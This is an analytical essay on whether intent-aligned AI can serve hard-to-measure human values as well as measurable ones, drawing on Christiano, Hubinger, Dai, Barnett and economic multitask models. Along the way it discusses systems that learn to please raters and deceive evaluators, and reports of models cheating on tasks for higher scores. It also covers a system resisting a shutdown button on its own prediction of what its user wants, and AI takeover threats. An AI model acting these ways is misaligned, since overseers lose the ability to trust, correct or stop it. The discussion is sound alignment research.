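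Christiano called this argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that somebody would find a solution through one of its gaps. One gap is that BAD has to work out the truth and then decide what to say, so honest reporting might take less computation, although he could not see how to use that in training. Another is that developers could use an earlier version of a model to help check the next one.

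If Ada asks how many crystals are in her warehouse, BAD and M\* will both give her the right number as long as someone might count them. If Ben asks whether the people in his town are content, M\* will answer truthfully, but BAD will say they are even if they aren't. If Ada and Ben each have a copy of BAD, the two copies could look equally faithful, although only Ada is getting the truth.

Christiano also feared that people who steered by easily measured proxies would lose to AI systems that took the whole picture into account. He imagined a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions of something and keeping whichever scores better. The company would use up everything it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, its research would stop and it would get into trouble with regulators.

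In his account, inaccessible information becomes dangerous when three conditions hold together:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they cannot judge plans by checkable consequences alone.
2. Inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage to whoever can act on it.
3. Some AI systems can use such information to gain influence, for example because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

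Ben meets the first condition, and the second is plausible in any complicated economy. For the third, Christiano had in mind an AI system with its own goals, but a system that faithfully served Ada would also fit. People can flourish only if one particular quantity is accessible, while a rival can be dangerous as long as at least one long-term goal is accessible. "As many crystals as possible in fifty years" might be accessible if a model trained to maximize crystals over fifty minutes keeps the same aim over longer periods.

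### The chief executive's assistant

In December 2020, Hubinger gave an example in which one person has both Ada's and Ben's goals. Developers build a powerful AI system that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably he also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. The system is much better at making money for Google than at improving the world, because current training methods work better for goals that are easy to measure. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money without realizing that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realize this but have no choice, because Google's competitors use similar systems.

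Hubinger concluded that people should want an AI system to be equally good at pursuing all the values they might give it, and proposed ways to measure this. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger (2019) had already described testing a single system for this value-neutrality by giving copies of it different goals.

The example does not yet show a loss, because a system that makes Pichai rich also increases his flexible influence, and he could spend the money on his other values later. He is worse off only if making the money damages those values along the way, if the company ends up controlling the money instead of him, or if the system is still bad at improving the world when he spends it, so that he keeps his share of influence but achieves less with it.

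Hubinger considered equal service relatively independent of intent alignment, at least when intent alignment is understood naively. Christiano seems to disagree. In the discussion of inaccessible information, someone asked him what would happen if a user didn't realize that a kind of resource was valuable. Christiano said he included this in the alignment problem. In his view, developers have failed to build competitive aligned AI if unaligned systems notice that a resource is valuable and aligned ones either don't notice or can't combine that fact with what their users want.

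Much of this disagreement is about words. Christiano's 2018 definition counts a sincere but clumsy assistant as intent-aligned. Hubinger can accept that, and Christiano can still say that alignment researchers have to fix the clumsiness. "Intent alignment" then describes what a system is trying to do, while "the alignment problem" covers a larger body of work that includes fixing the clumsiness.

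Fixing the terms leaves open whether Pichai's assistant is trying equally hard to fulfill every wish but lacks skill at some, or has learned, like BAD, to produce whatever Pichai will rate highly. If it has learned to seek high ratings, it would still act like a faithful servant on wishes about money, because auditors keep ratings fairly close to real profits. On wishes about the state of the world, nobody could tell the difference until much later. The system would then never have been intent-aligned, and Pichai would have been wrong to think he had checked. More practice might cure a lack of skill, but if the scores come from the same raters, it would make BAD better at pleasing them.

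A partly faithful system might also help to repair its own weakness. Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on Christiano's story, expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it immediately to make better-aligned AI, and to reverse most of the damage done by pursuing measurable goals. Another commenter replied that such a system might aim at the wrong thing in this work too, unless people could check its solutions. Research on automating alignment work has started with problems where results can be checked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses failures that public benchmarks can measure, partly because people may miss an automated researcher's errors in work that is hard to judge.

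### Checking resources instead of outcomes

A defender of the hopeful view can accept most of this and still argue that Ben keeps his share. Until he spends, Ben needs only a system that is good at gathering flexible influence, and developers can check that skill for every principal. An accountant can confirm whether Ben's $100 million has grown to $432 million without judging what makes a society good. If so, poor supervision of hard goals lowers only Ben's yield, and only once he starts to spend.

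Christiano doubts that even this much can be checked. His pairs hint at why, since they contrast wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, with effective control over resources, which is hard to measure. Ben can read his bank statement, but he needs to know who really controls the account and what would happen if he tried to spend the money. A system that has learned to make the statement look good could borrow heavily, alienate an important ally or leak a valuable secret, and none of it would appear in the balance. Rivals could also tempt Ben into bad bargains by hiding the real costs. He might hold $432 million on paper and find that $200 million of it secures somebody else's debts.

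Hidden debts and offended allies are a problem for Ada too, because she also has to gather resources before she makes her crystals, and her accountant can't see debts and alliances any better than Ben's can. As long as both rely on accounts, Ben is only slightly worse off when checking resources. Ada does better only if her system can judge a plan by the crystals it will eventually produce. Her system could then allow for every hidden debt and offended ally without having to explain them to her. Ben's system would need to judge how good a position the plan leaves him in, which depends on facts that its trainers could not check.

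Perhaps Ben could temporarily use a goal like Ada's. A commenter suggested to Christiano that a system could aim to increase a person's average ability to achieve many different goals. Someone with the means to paint many houses blue, for instance, probably also has the means to pursue what they really care about. The commenter conceded that this average is also inaccessible, though less so than a person's true values. Christiano agreed that a way to measure it would be progress, but said it would leave out things such as safety and the integrity of people's deliberation. Ben would care about both, since a rival who manipulated him into changing his mind would not need to take his money.

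Ngo's side of the exchange under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* gives Ben some more hope. Ngo argued that chasing an easy metric helps only when success depends on people who look at that metric. In his view, a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes sustainable growth, and the company that runs on A/B tests would not last. Christiano replied that long-run profit and survival are also easy to measure, and that firms can pursue them through shorter-term measures of the same thing. Both arguments imply that developers will have a strong commercial reason to build systems with good judgment about debts, allies and reputation, which Ben can buy too, but much less reason to build systems with good judgment about whether a town is flourishing.

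### Telling a faithful system to hold back

In the comments under *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Shah suggested a simpler remedy to Hubinger, which was to tell the system not to push too hard on the parts of a person's values it understands until it has figured out the others. A system that was trying to help would obey. Pichai, for example, could tell his assistant to pass up any profit that might harm the public in ways the assistant could not yet assess.

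This would help Ben a great deal when he spends. His system would not fill a region with factories until it had learned what else he cared about. He loses little by waiting, because his money can keep earning in the meantime.

Holding back while he gathers resources costs Ben more. If caution reduces his growth from 5% a year to 4%, then after thirty years he has about $324 million to Ada's $432 million, and his share has fallen from 50% to 43%. Hubinger's worry about competitors applies here, since Google could not hold back for long if its rivals did not. The instruction also requires the system to identify which parts of Ben's values it has learned poorly, and a trainer who cannot judge its advice about schools may be no better able to judge whether its confidence in that advice is justified.

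The remedy would also fail on a system like BAD, which would hold back only as far as its evaluators could see. Christiano's public warnings in November 2026 were about systems of this sort. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened that year's Hinton Lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) attributes the reasoning behind the warning to Christiano and the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argue that training on people's ratings, a method Christiano helped to invent, rewards an AI system for getting a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help. Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

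Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that, according to developers' own reports, recent leading models sometimes cheat for a higher score. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a drop should reassure Ada more than Ben, because testers find cheating most easily on work they know how to check.

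In an interview the same month, Christiano described the aim as a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at almost everything) that does what people ask in the way they mean it. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

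## The objection that principals must still say what they want

Even if developers build a system that does what people ask in the way they mean it, people still have to ask for something. Ada can ask for crystals, but Ben may have nothing so definite to ask for. Because the system relies on its principal's intentions, Ben's may have to stop and ask him what he wants, or act on a guess, while Ada's gets to work.

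Ben could be in one of three positions. He may know what he wants but not have said it, because he takes it for granted that a clinic should open at hours when people can come. He may be unable to put what he wants into words. For example, he might recognize a friendly street when he walks down it but be unable to write the planning rules for one. Or he may not have decided what he wants, perhaps because he values both close communities and the freedom to leave them and has never settled how much of one he would give up for the other.

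If Ben has not said what he wants, his system can find out in a short conversation. If he cannot put it into words, the system can show him examples and watch how he reacts, which takes longer. Neither method works on a question he has not decided. If the system presses him, he may make up an answer on the spot, which the system may then treat as his settled view.

### Asking later

The main reply to the objection is that Ben can defer the question by telling his system to keep him safe, gain resources and ask him later. This instruction is as short as Ada's and works in all three positions. Christiano gave a similar one in the discussion under his 2019 essay: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." He thought it would be much worse for a system to estimate its user's values and then optimize for the estimate. Any mistakes about Ben would then be built into the system's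 goal, whereas a system that plans to ask him can still discover them.

Dai could not see how a deferring system would plan as well as its rivals. Ada's system can work backwards from crystals, but Ben's has no such final goal. Christiano answered that Ben's system would look for a strategy that was good for Ben. Even if it understood nothing about him, it should do no worse than a system looking for strategies that help with a wide variety of long-term goals. Ben would then get at least some minimum share, since his system can be sure that he will want money and security whatever he decides. The size of that minimum depends on how much worse a system plans when it doesn't know the final goal.

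The instruction is short because it refers to Ben instead of describing what he wants. Christiano points out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of someone's values only if that person is available. Ada's system would keep making crystals after her death if she had written down her goal, but if Ben dies before deciding what he wants, nobody can complete the description of his values.

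### Keeping Ben alive and his judgment intact

In Christiano's example, an AI system that cares only about paperclips gains an edge over people by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on. He notes that machines that pursue a written goal might also be vulnerable, because they depend on complex infrastructure, which may be harder to protect than an ecosystem. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though he thinks this would almost certainly never be necessary.

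Ben cannot think while he is frozen, so cold storage only postpones his decision. He also wants to live for reasons unrelated to being the only record of his values. Christiano concedes that it may be hard to separate people as a store of values from people as something they themselves value, and that this could make people harder to defend.

If Ben's system does whatever Ben wants, a rival can change what he wants instead of killing him. As a defense, Christiano suggests that Ben talk to other people only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano expects people to be fairly happy to keep physically away from anything dangerous, but to find losing contact with one another much harder to accept, and they may refuse to do it.

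Ada could prevent this kind of attack by making her instruction irrevocable. She would be rash to do it soon, since even a definition of diamond can be mistaken, but she could do it long before Ben could. Ben is waiting because he expects to change his mind. He will learn what makes a society good from arguments, friends and experience, and a manipulator can influence him through any of them.

The danger also builds up while he waits. If somebody has a 1% chance each year of corrupting his judgment beyond repair, the chance over thirty years is about 26%:

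1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

Ben would still hold his half of the money, so his accounts would show no loss, but his system would spend it on somebody else's goal. Guarding him also costs money, and slower growth would reduce his share, as holding back would. Deferral can therefore reduce either his yield or his share.

Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to persuade people to maximize the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. People who hold the simple ideology can then win converts in a way that others cannot copy. This could matter even before AI becomes powerful. Even if no one took Ben's money or changed his mind, he could lose influence if the people who would have worked with him joined a simpler cause.

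Christiano does not offer a defense against this, but he does distinguish between two kinds of persuasion. He is content for people to change their values through the kinds of argument and deliberation he endorses, and has some sympathy with future people who have been persuaded by increasingly sophisticated arguments. But if somebody ran a brute-force search for an argument that would make people want to maximize complexity, he would not conclude that maximizing it was probably fine. To protect Ben without cutting him off from good arguments, a system would have to tell the two kinds apart. That is difficult because, as Christiano noted when writing about inaccessible information, people can check whether an argument convinces them much more easily than whether it is correct.

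### Bargaining for somebody who has not decided

Ada's advantage in striking explicit compromises may grow as AI improves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AI systems to coordinate much more cheaply than people do, and on a larger scale. They might, for example, merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If Ada's function is *U*ₐ and her partner's is *U*ₚ, the merged system could maximize

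U = wUₐ + (1 − w)Uₚ

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the partners negotiate. Ben has no such function to contribute. He would also want to keep the power to stop the merged system and change its instructions, and a partner with settled goals might not accept that.

Christiano worries that unaligned AI systems with 1% of the world's resources could form a highly efficient coalition, while the people who hold the rest could not form 99 coalitions to match it. He thinks the damage is limited by how much efficiency a large coalition gains and by how well people can pool resources by other means, such as lotteries and votes. A lasting gain would matter much more than a one-time gain. If merging made Ada's side 10% richer once, Ben's share would fall from 50% to about 48%. If it instead raised her side's growth from 5% to 6% a year while his stayed at 5%, his share would fall to 43%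 after thirty years.

Christiano thought it relatively unlikely that a large group of people with shared, explicit values would become a major force without AI. Dai was less sure than Christiano that lotteries and votes would work well enough, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. The objection overstates Ben's problem, because he can enter a lottery or hold a veto without saying what he wants. But he still has to deal with meetings, monitoring and disputes that he could have avoided with a formula.

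Threats are a different problem. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Lukas Finnveden later sorted Christiano's list of failures into groups. He put easier coordination with the cases where some goals make influence intrinsically easier to gather, and put threats in a separate group, where the problem is that the total is not fixed. That separation seems right for Ada and Ben, because Ada cannot make crystals in a destroyed world, so a threat to destroy it would be hardly more credible from her than from Ben. But she might find it easier than Ben to commit in advance to a hard bargaining position, since he has reserved the right to change his mind.

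Ben may be unable to delay some bargains. Dai suggested that people might need to make highly consequential decisions early, before their systems have done much computation. The concern comes from speculative work on bargaining with other civilizations, in which learning more about the other side can change an agent's position. Finnveden replied that computation in general should be harmless. A system can spend years designing better cooling for its hardware, as long as it learns nothing relevant to those bargains. Dealing with rivals on Earth might teach it something relevant, but its principal could then hand the bargaining to a new system without that knowledge. If this works, Ben can put off even these decisions, though his system would have to avoid certain kinds of knowledge.

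### Whether a system should respect its user's mistakes

Dai's main objection in 2019 was that users make mistakes. Suppose Ben forbids his system to invest in shipping because he wrongly thinks ports have no future, and Ada's system buys the ports. Dai argued that if a corrigible system (one that accepts correction from the people responsible for it) respects its user's mistakes, it will do much worse than a system that correctly understands the user's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. The gap would be larger if unaligned systems could exploit the mistakes. Users may also fail to understand a subtle strategy, and a system that does only what its user understands cannot match a rival that uses one. Dai saw a fundamental tension between respecting people's short-term preferences and competing in the long run.

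Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like a request to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." He agreed with part of the worry, saying that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and that this failure probably belonged in his essay. Ben could make this mistake too, because being free to instruct his system also leaves him free to give everything away.

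Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier posts had described much narrower preferences. In one, a system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone, and it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals to serve the user's long-term values. Christiano seemed to Dai to use "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that a system was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

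Christiano explained that the narrow designs were meant for one step of training and were not supposed to exceed their overseer's abilities. The system people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about resources would reflect everything unaligned systems knew. He also said that he meant preferences on reflection. A user often cannot tell whether he is in control of a situation, so an instruction to keep him in control makes sense only if "control" means what he would count as control after adequate thought. On this reading, Ben's system could buy the ports without waiting for Ben to understand what it understood, as long as he would want it to if he did.

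Issa Rice, who was also finding the discussion confusing, listed six ways in which a preference could be "short" or "long". Christiano then said which of them he had in mind:

| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the preference looks | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the system optimizes | The person's estimate of the next action's value | Open-ended progress towards a goal | Short |
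| How much the person has reflected | Current opinion | Opinion after long reflection | Long |
| How far the system searches | Misses interesting consequences | Finds them | Separate: it concerns skill, not aims |
| How to read "what the person wants" | *De dicto*: whatever fits the description | *De re*: the particular thing wanted | Separate |
| How the person judges a plan | Understands the reasons without AI help | Evaluates the reasons with AI help | Not part of the definition |

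Abram Demski, another AI researcher, found it odd that Christiano chose "short" for the time horizon. Someone might on reflection enjoy the taste of candy and avoid it only for long-term reasons, so a system that served only short-term preferences would seem bound to supply candy. Christiano answered that he ranks what happens in the near future partly by its later consequences. When he writes about short-term preferences, he is usually thinking of control, knowledge and acquiring resources.

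Rice also doubted that a system could follow a person's preferences on reflection without upsetting the person. People reflect because they expect to change their views, so Ben now and Ben after reflection will disagree about many things. Dai illustrated this difficulty with a shutdown button. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. If Ben tries to switch his system off, but the system predicts that on reflection he would want it to keep running, it might resist him, and its prediction might be wrong.

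Christiano replied that a well-calibrated system that understood people well enough to follow such arguments should be right on average when it chose not to defer. He also thought that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution, even where people on reflection would prefer something else. With that precaution, Ben's system would obey the button even when he pressed it by mistake or because a rival had persuaded him to. A system that obeyed only when it predicted he would approve on reflection could avoid this, but the button would not protect him when the system had misjudged him.

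Dai added that a system would need to learn how Ben reflects and start from an accurate picture of his state of mind, and doubted that either was easy. Christiano agreed that the system still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail is to build one that isn't. He did not claim to have a precise definition of the right thing. Reflection might even make a person selfish, with values opposed to the ones he holds now. Christiano claimed only that some idealized process of reflection is the best mechanism people can hope for, because they could make any better method part of that process.

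The last disagreement was about resources that users do not recognize as valuable, such as strategic locations, reputations, and technologies that take a long time to develop. Christiano argued that if Ben expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than his own, it would clearly be better, in Ben's view, for his system to copy them. Dai replied that a chess player facing a superhuman AI may know that it is taking better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to an AI of his own that plays directly to win. Christiano had already said that he probably would not have time to continue, and the exchange ended there.

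The exchange settled what Christiano was proposing. Ben's system would act without copying its rivals' moves one at a time or waiting for Ben to understand its own, so his ignorance of strategy need not hold it back. The exchange left open whether a system could learn what he would approve on reflection, and whether it could stay under his control while making moves he did not understand. The chess example does not show that this is impossible. A chess player can delegate the moves because the rules define winning, and Ben could do the same if his system had an equally good measure of flexible influence. Without one, he has to trust the system's judgment about which positions are worth having.

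### Telling a language model in plain words

Deferral would be less of a burden if Ben could say more at the start. Language models now let him describe a wish in ordinary words, without turning it into a formula. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this was real progress on what researchers at MIRI called value identification, a problem they had expected to be hard. Barnett describes the problem as specifying a function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is.

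In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man who wants to save his mother from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. He has not asked for her to be alive or unhurt, so a device that grants exactly what he specified could throw her out of the building. Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what users meant in cases like this, and that, at least in text, its answers about which outcomes were good or bad were about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

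Barnett distinguished understanding human values from openly stating judgments about them. A system might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a source of them, because it could lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, so people could check and use them. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a more capable model whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as an adequate value function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He thought the complexity of values means that AI systems must learn them instead of getting them from a programmer, but reveals little about how hard alignment is.

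A model that can explain human values while it is still weak gives people time to use the explanation. Nobody in the dispute doubted that a superintelligence could work out what people want, but a later reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that this was little help, because the superintelligence might have killed everyone by then. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would handle language so well so early.

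Yudkowsky rejected the argument in the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting something into the system's preferences. Complexity, in his view, makes this harder and more dangerous because developers have to get something complicated into the preferences, not just a single bit of information. Barnett answered that his point was about having a usable statement of human values, and that he had never said MIRI expected AI to have trouble understanding people.

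Other participants disagreed about how much such a statement is worth. One said that a short program could tell a system to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody would consider this a solution to part of alignment. Another replied that the person on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than the system and would not know the context, whereas a language model inside the system could use everything the system knew. Vojta Kovarik, who largely shared MIRI's view, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but considered it an open question whether much more powerful systems would still do so under strong optimization, without coming to care about something else, such as winning approval.

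A further comment explains why better models may not close the gap between Ada and Ben. It concerns the relative complexity of goals given what a system already knows. Let *K*(*g* | *M*) be the length of the shortest description of goal *g* for a system that already has a model *M* of the world. As *M* improves, both crystals and flourishing become easier to describe. Suppose the lengths fall to 20 bits for crystals and 60 bits for flourishing. If training produced goals with probabilities proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, it would still favor crystals by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Real training does not draw goals at random like this, but the calculation shows that the difference in length can still matter when both descriptions are short.

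Intent alignment would remove that difference from training, because Ada's and Ben's systems would both have the goal of doing what their principal wants. Ben would still have to supply the missing 40 bits of information, but forty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could do that. So if Yudkowsky is right, Ben's main risk is that developers never get his system to care about what he wants, and complex values increase that risk. The hopeful view assumes that developers have succeeded. In that case, Barnett's argument matters a great deal, because it concerns how much Ben still has to explain.

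A principal would have to explain much less to an intent-aligned AI than to a contractor. If he asks for clinics that people will use, a model can infer that the clinics need nurses, a bus stop and evening hours. If he cannot say what makes a street friendly, it can describe twenty streets and ask which he prefers. How well models make such guesses needs to be tested, but wishes he leaves unspoken and wishes he cannot put into words both become easier to convey.

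An undecided question is different because Barnett's standard is the judgment of ordinary people, and they disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for a close community. Ben could use a model that matched their judgment to learn what most people choose and what they later regret. He could also use it to predict what he would choose after ten years of thought, but the prediction would depend on what he read and whom he met in those years, so he would first have to decide which experiences to assume.

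Even the skeptics' plan would have the AI do something like defer to Ben. One commenter in the same discussion replied that no sane plan would put a model's picture of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. The commenter argued that developers should instead try to instill concepts such as corrigibility and low impact, which were absent from the training data because people do not have those values. Another commenter answered that people do discuss such concepts, and described corrigibility as continuing to do what certain people say. A system built on the first commenter's plan would still need Ben to be alive, in his right mind and able to answer when it asked.

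## Formal models of unequal service

Both objections predict that faithful AI systems can serve Ada better than Ben. Measuring the difference requires a common scale for crystals and flourishing. Hubinger proposed one in December 2020, together with the example of Google's chief executive. The scale measures how selective the system is among the plans it could have followed, regardless of how much it produces.

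### Service measured in bits

Imagine a list of every plan open to a system, ranked from best to worst for one goal. A very simple chooser picks a plan at random from the top fraction *q* of the list. To measure a real system, find the largest *q* at which the simple chooser does at least as well. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but a narrower selection never does worse, so the smallest *q* would be close to zero for every system.) The system's optimization power for that goal, in bits, is

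power = −log₂ q

Each extra bit of power means that matching the system would take a random draw from a group of top plans half as large. If Ada's system does as well for crystals as a random draw from the top 1 in 1,024 plans, it has 10 bits of power. If Ben's does only as well for flourishing as a random draw from the top 1 in 16, it has 4 bits.

Hubinger calls a system, or the training process behind it, compatible with strategy-stealing if its power has a small standard deviation across a set of goals. Ada's and Ben's systems average 7 bits, and each is 3 bits from that average, so the standard deviation is 3 bits. If both people instead ask for money and security, and both systems manage 10 bits, the standard deviation is 0, and the 6-bit gap appears only when Ada and Ben start to spend.

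Whether the system passes therefore depends on which goals the set includes. Hubinger includes all the values that people might actually want an AI system to pursue, so Ben's final values count and the system fails. For the hopeful view to hold, a system has to pass on only two goals, "resources for Ada" and "resources for Ben".

Ranking plans makes it possible to compare an easy goal with a very hard one, because even a nearly hopeless goal has a best 1 in 1,024 plans. But ranks don't measure how much better one plan is than another. If the plans' values for Ben are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a draw from the top 1 in 16 is worth about 97 on average and a draw from the top 1 in 1,024 is worth nearly 100, so he loses only three points by missing 6 bits. If only one plan in 1,000 does any good, he loses almost everything by missing the same 6 bits, because a draw from the top 1 in 1,024 always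 gives him that plan and a draw from the top 1 in 16 gives it to him 1.6% of the time.

The list also needs a rule for how much each plan counts. Hubinger favored a universal prior, which gives more weight to plans that a shorter computer program can produce. This can make a system look more powerful just because its goal is long. Suppose each system consists of a 10-bit planner with its principal's goal written into it, and the goal takes 20 bits for crystals and 60 for flourishing. The programs are then 30 and 70 bits long. Ben's 70-bit program is much rarer under the prior, so it appears to have 40 bits more power, although the planner is the same. A commenter suggested correcting for the length of the goal, and Hubinger agreed. Subtracting the goal lengths leaves 10 bits for each system.

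Another commenter was not sure that the correction was wanted. Ben can't simply take over a system with Ada's goal written into it, so perhaps a good definition should count that against the system. A third proposed measuring separately how much a system must be changed to redirect it and how much power it has afterwards. That seems better for Ada and Ben, since Ben may have to explain more than Ada even if the system then serves them equally well.

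### The earlier version and its uses

Hubinger's first attempt, in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, compared amounts instead of ranks. It adapted attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an AI system's side effects, which looks at how far an action changes the system's ability to achieve various goals. That method averages the changes, and Hubinger took their spread:

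spread = standard deviation, over all goals g, of [V(g, system) − V(g, nothing)]

Here V(*g*, system) is the expected value for goal *g* if the system works for it, and V(*g*, nothing) is the expected value if the system does nothing. The first draft used the size of each change and ignored its sign. Alex Turner, who developed the original method, pointed out that this would have made a system that gave Ada 10 points and took 10 from Ben look perfectly neutral.

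Unlike the later version, this one needs a common unit for all goals. It also fails on goals that no effort can advance. A commenter under Hubinger's post gave the example of making perpetual motion machines. If a system gains 100 points for crystals and none for perpetual motion, the spread is 50, and the system looks biased even though no system could make such a machine. Counting bits does not solve this. A random draw from the entire list produces as many perpetual motion machines as the best system could, so every system scores zero bits on that goal. Hubinger excluded such cases by requiring that a narrower selection always do strictly better. Ben may well have an impossible wish, such as for his late mother to have seen the clinic, and no system should lose marks for failing to grant it.

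Hubinger wanted to make oversight less of a handicap. Some strategies a system needs to compete are hard to justify to its overseer. If the system could show that a strategy was neutral, the overseer could allow it without following every step. Ben could then let his system buy a port without understanding why, as long as he had good evidence that the same method would work equally well for anyone.

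Getting that evidence would be difficult. Hubinger hoped to split a model into a neutral part that plans and a part that holds the goal, but Shah did not expect the two to separate cleanly. A commenter worried that a deceptive model could behave neutrally while being measured. Hubinger replied that the test concerns the model's internal procedure, not its output, but accepted that a model that plans beyond the test might still cheat. Hubinger also left open how to compute the measure without a full list of human values or a sample of the situations the system will meet.

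### One system or all agents

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Dai pointed out that the post mixed two meanings of neutrality. In the first, someone gives each copy of an AI system a different goal and checks whether some copies do better. In the second, someone looks at all the agents in the world, with whatever systems they have, and checks whether some values gain at the expense of others.

A system can pass the first test in a world that fails the second. If a company builds a neutral system and sells it only to crystal miners, Ada pulls ahead of Ben. Conversely, if one company's system is better at crystals and another's is better at flourishing, neither is neutral, but Ada and Ben can each buy the one that suits them and stay level. Hubinger expected the two tests to give the same result in practice, because developers would rather copy an advanced system than design a new one. If everyone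 uses copies of one system, any bias in it affects the whole world, and Ben has no different system to switch to.

Hubinger also acknowledged that the 2019 measure changed what neutrality preserves. Strategy-stealing originally concerned the distribution of resources, but the measure moved towards the distribution of value, meaning how well each goal fares. Ben's share corresponds to the distribution of resources, while the distribution of value also depends on his yield.

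### Why rewards favor measurable work

Hubinger's measures can detect unequal service but do not explain it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom offered an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

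The simplest version takes one line of algebra. A contractor spends *m* hours on measured work and *u* hours on unmeasured work, and gets a fixed wage *F* plus a bonus *b* for each measured hour. The effort costs him C(*m* + *u*), which depends only on the total. He wants to maximize

F + b·m − C(m + u)

Moving one hour from unmeasured to measured work earns him *b* and loses him nothing. So if *b* is any amount above zero, he does no unmeasured work. If *b* is zero, he doesn't care how he divides his time and will follow instructions, up to the number of hours he is happy to work without a bonus.

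Suppose a worker puts in eight hours for a fixed wage and would put in ten with a bonus. Ben wants clinics that treat people well, so the value to him is the hours spent opening clinics multiplied by the hours spent on care. A fixed wage gets him 4 × 4 = 16, while a bonus for each clinic gets him 10 × 0 = 0, because the worker spends all ten hours opening clinics. Ada wants only crystals, so the value to her is the hours spent making them, and a bonus raises it from 8 to 10. Ben should therefore choose the fixed wage and Ada the bonus. Ada then gets everything that ten hours can produce, while Ben gets 16 of the 25 he would get if the worker split ten hours evenly.

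Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage, even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. They used this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A builder in a hurry might skimp on details that the homeowner can't easily check. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they use such bonuses more often.

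Rewarding measured work does not always draw effort away from unmeasured work. If doing one task makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one. Employers can also separate the tasks, giving the measurable ones to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to a worker with weak incentives. Ben could similarly use one AI system, trained hard on financial results, to make money and another to advise him on schools. This would stop the first task from crowding out the second, but it would not give the second system a good training signal.

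### From wages to training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to AI systems, with the training score in place of the bonus. They suppose that the principal gives each quality of the work a weight *w*, and that evaluators score some of the qualities with weights *r*. The system then behaves as if its own weights were

checked quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

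unchecked quality: (1 − λ)w

The number λ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far the score drives the system's behavior, as opposed to what the principal wants. Take two qualities that matter equally, one checked and one not, with every *w* and *r* equal to 1, and let each quality grow with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is half and half. The system's actual split depends on λ:

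| λ | Effort on the checked quality | Effort on the unchecked quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Wang and Huang prove that a system gives unchecked qualities less attention than would be best for its principal whenever λ is above zero and evaluators check fewer qualities than matter. They describe the result as structural and independent of the training method. That description is too strong as an answer to the hopeful view, which assumes a system that is trying to do what its principal wants. Such a system has a λ of zero in this model, so the distortion disappears.

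Their result also does not apply to goals with only one quality, which they set aside as unrealistic for complex work. Ada's goal is close to that case. If the score is the number of crystals, even a system that optimizes only its score serves her well, whereas Ben needs λ to be near zero.

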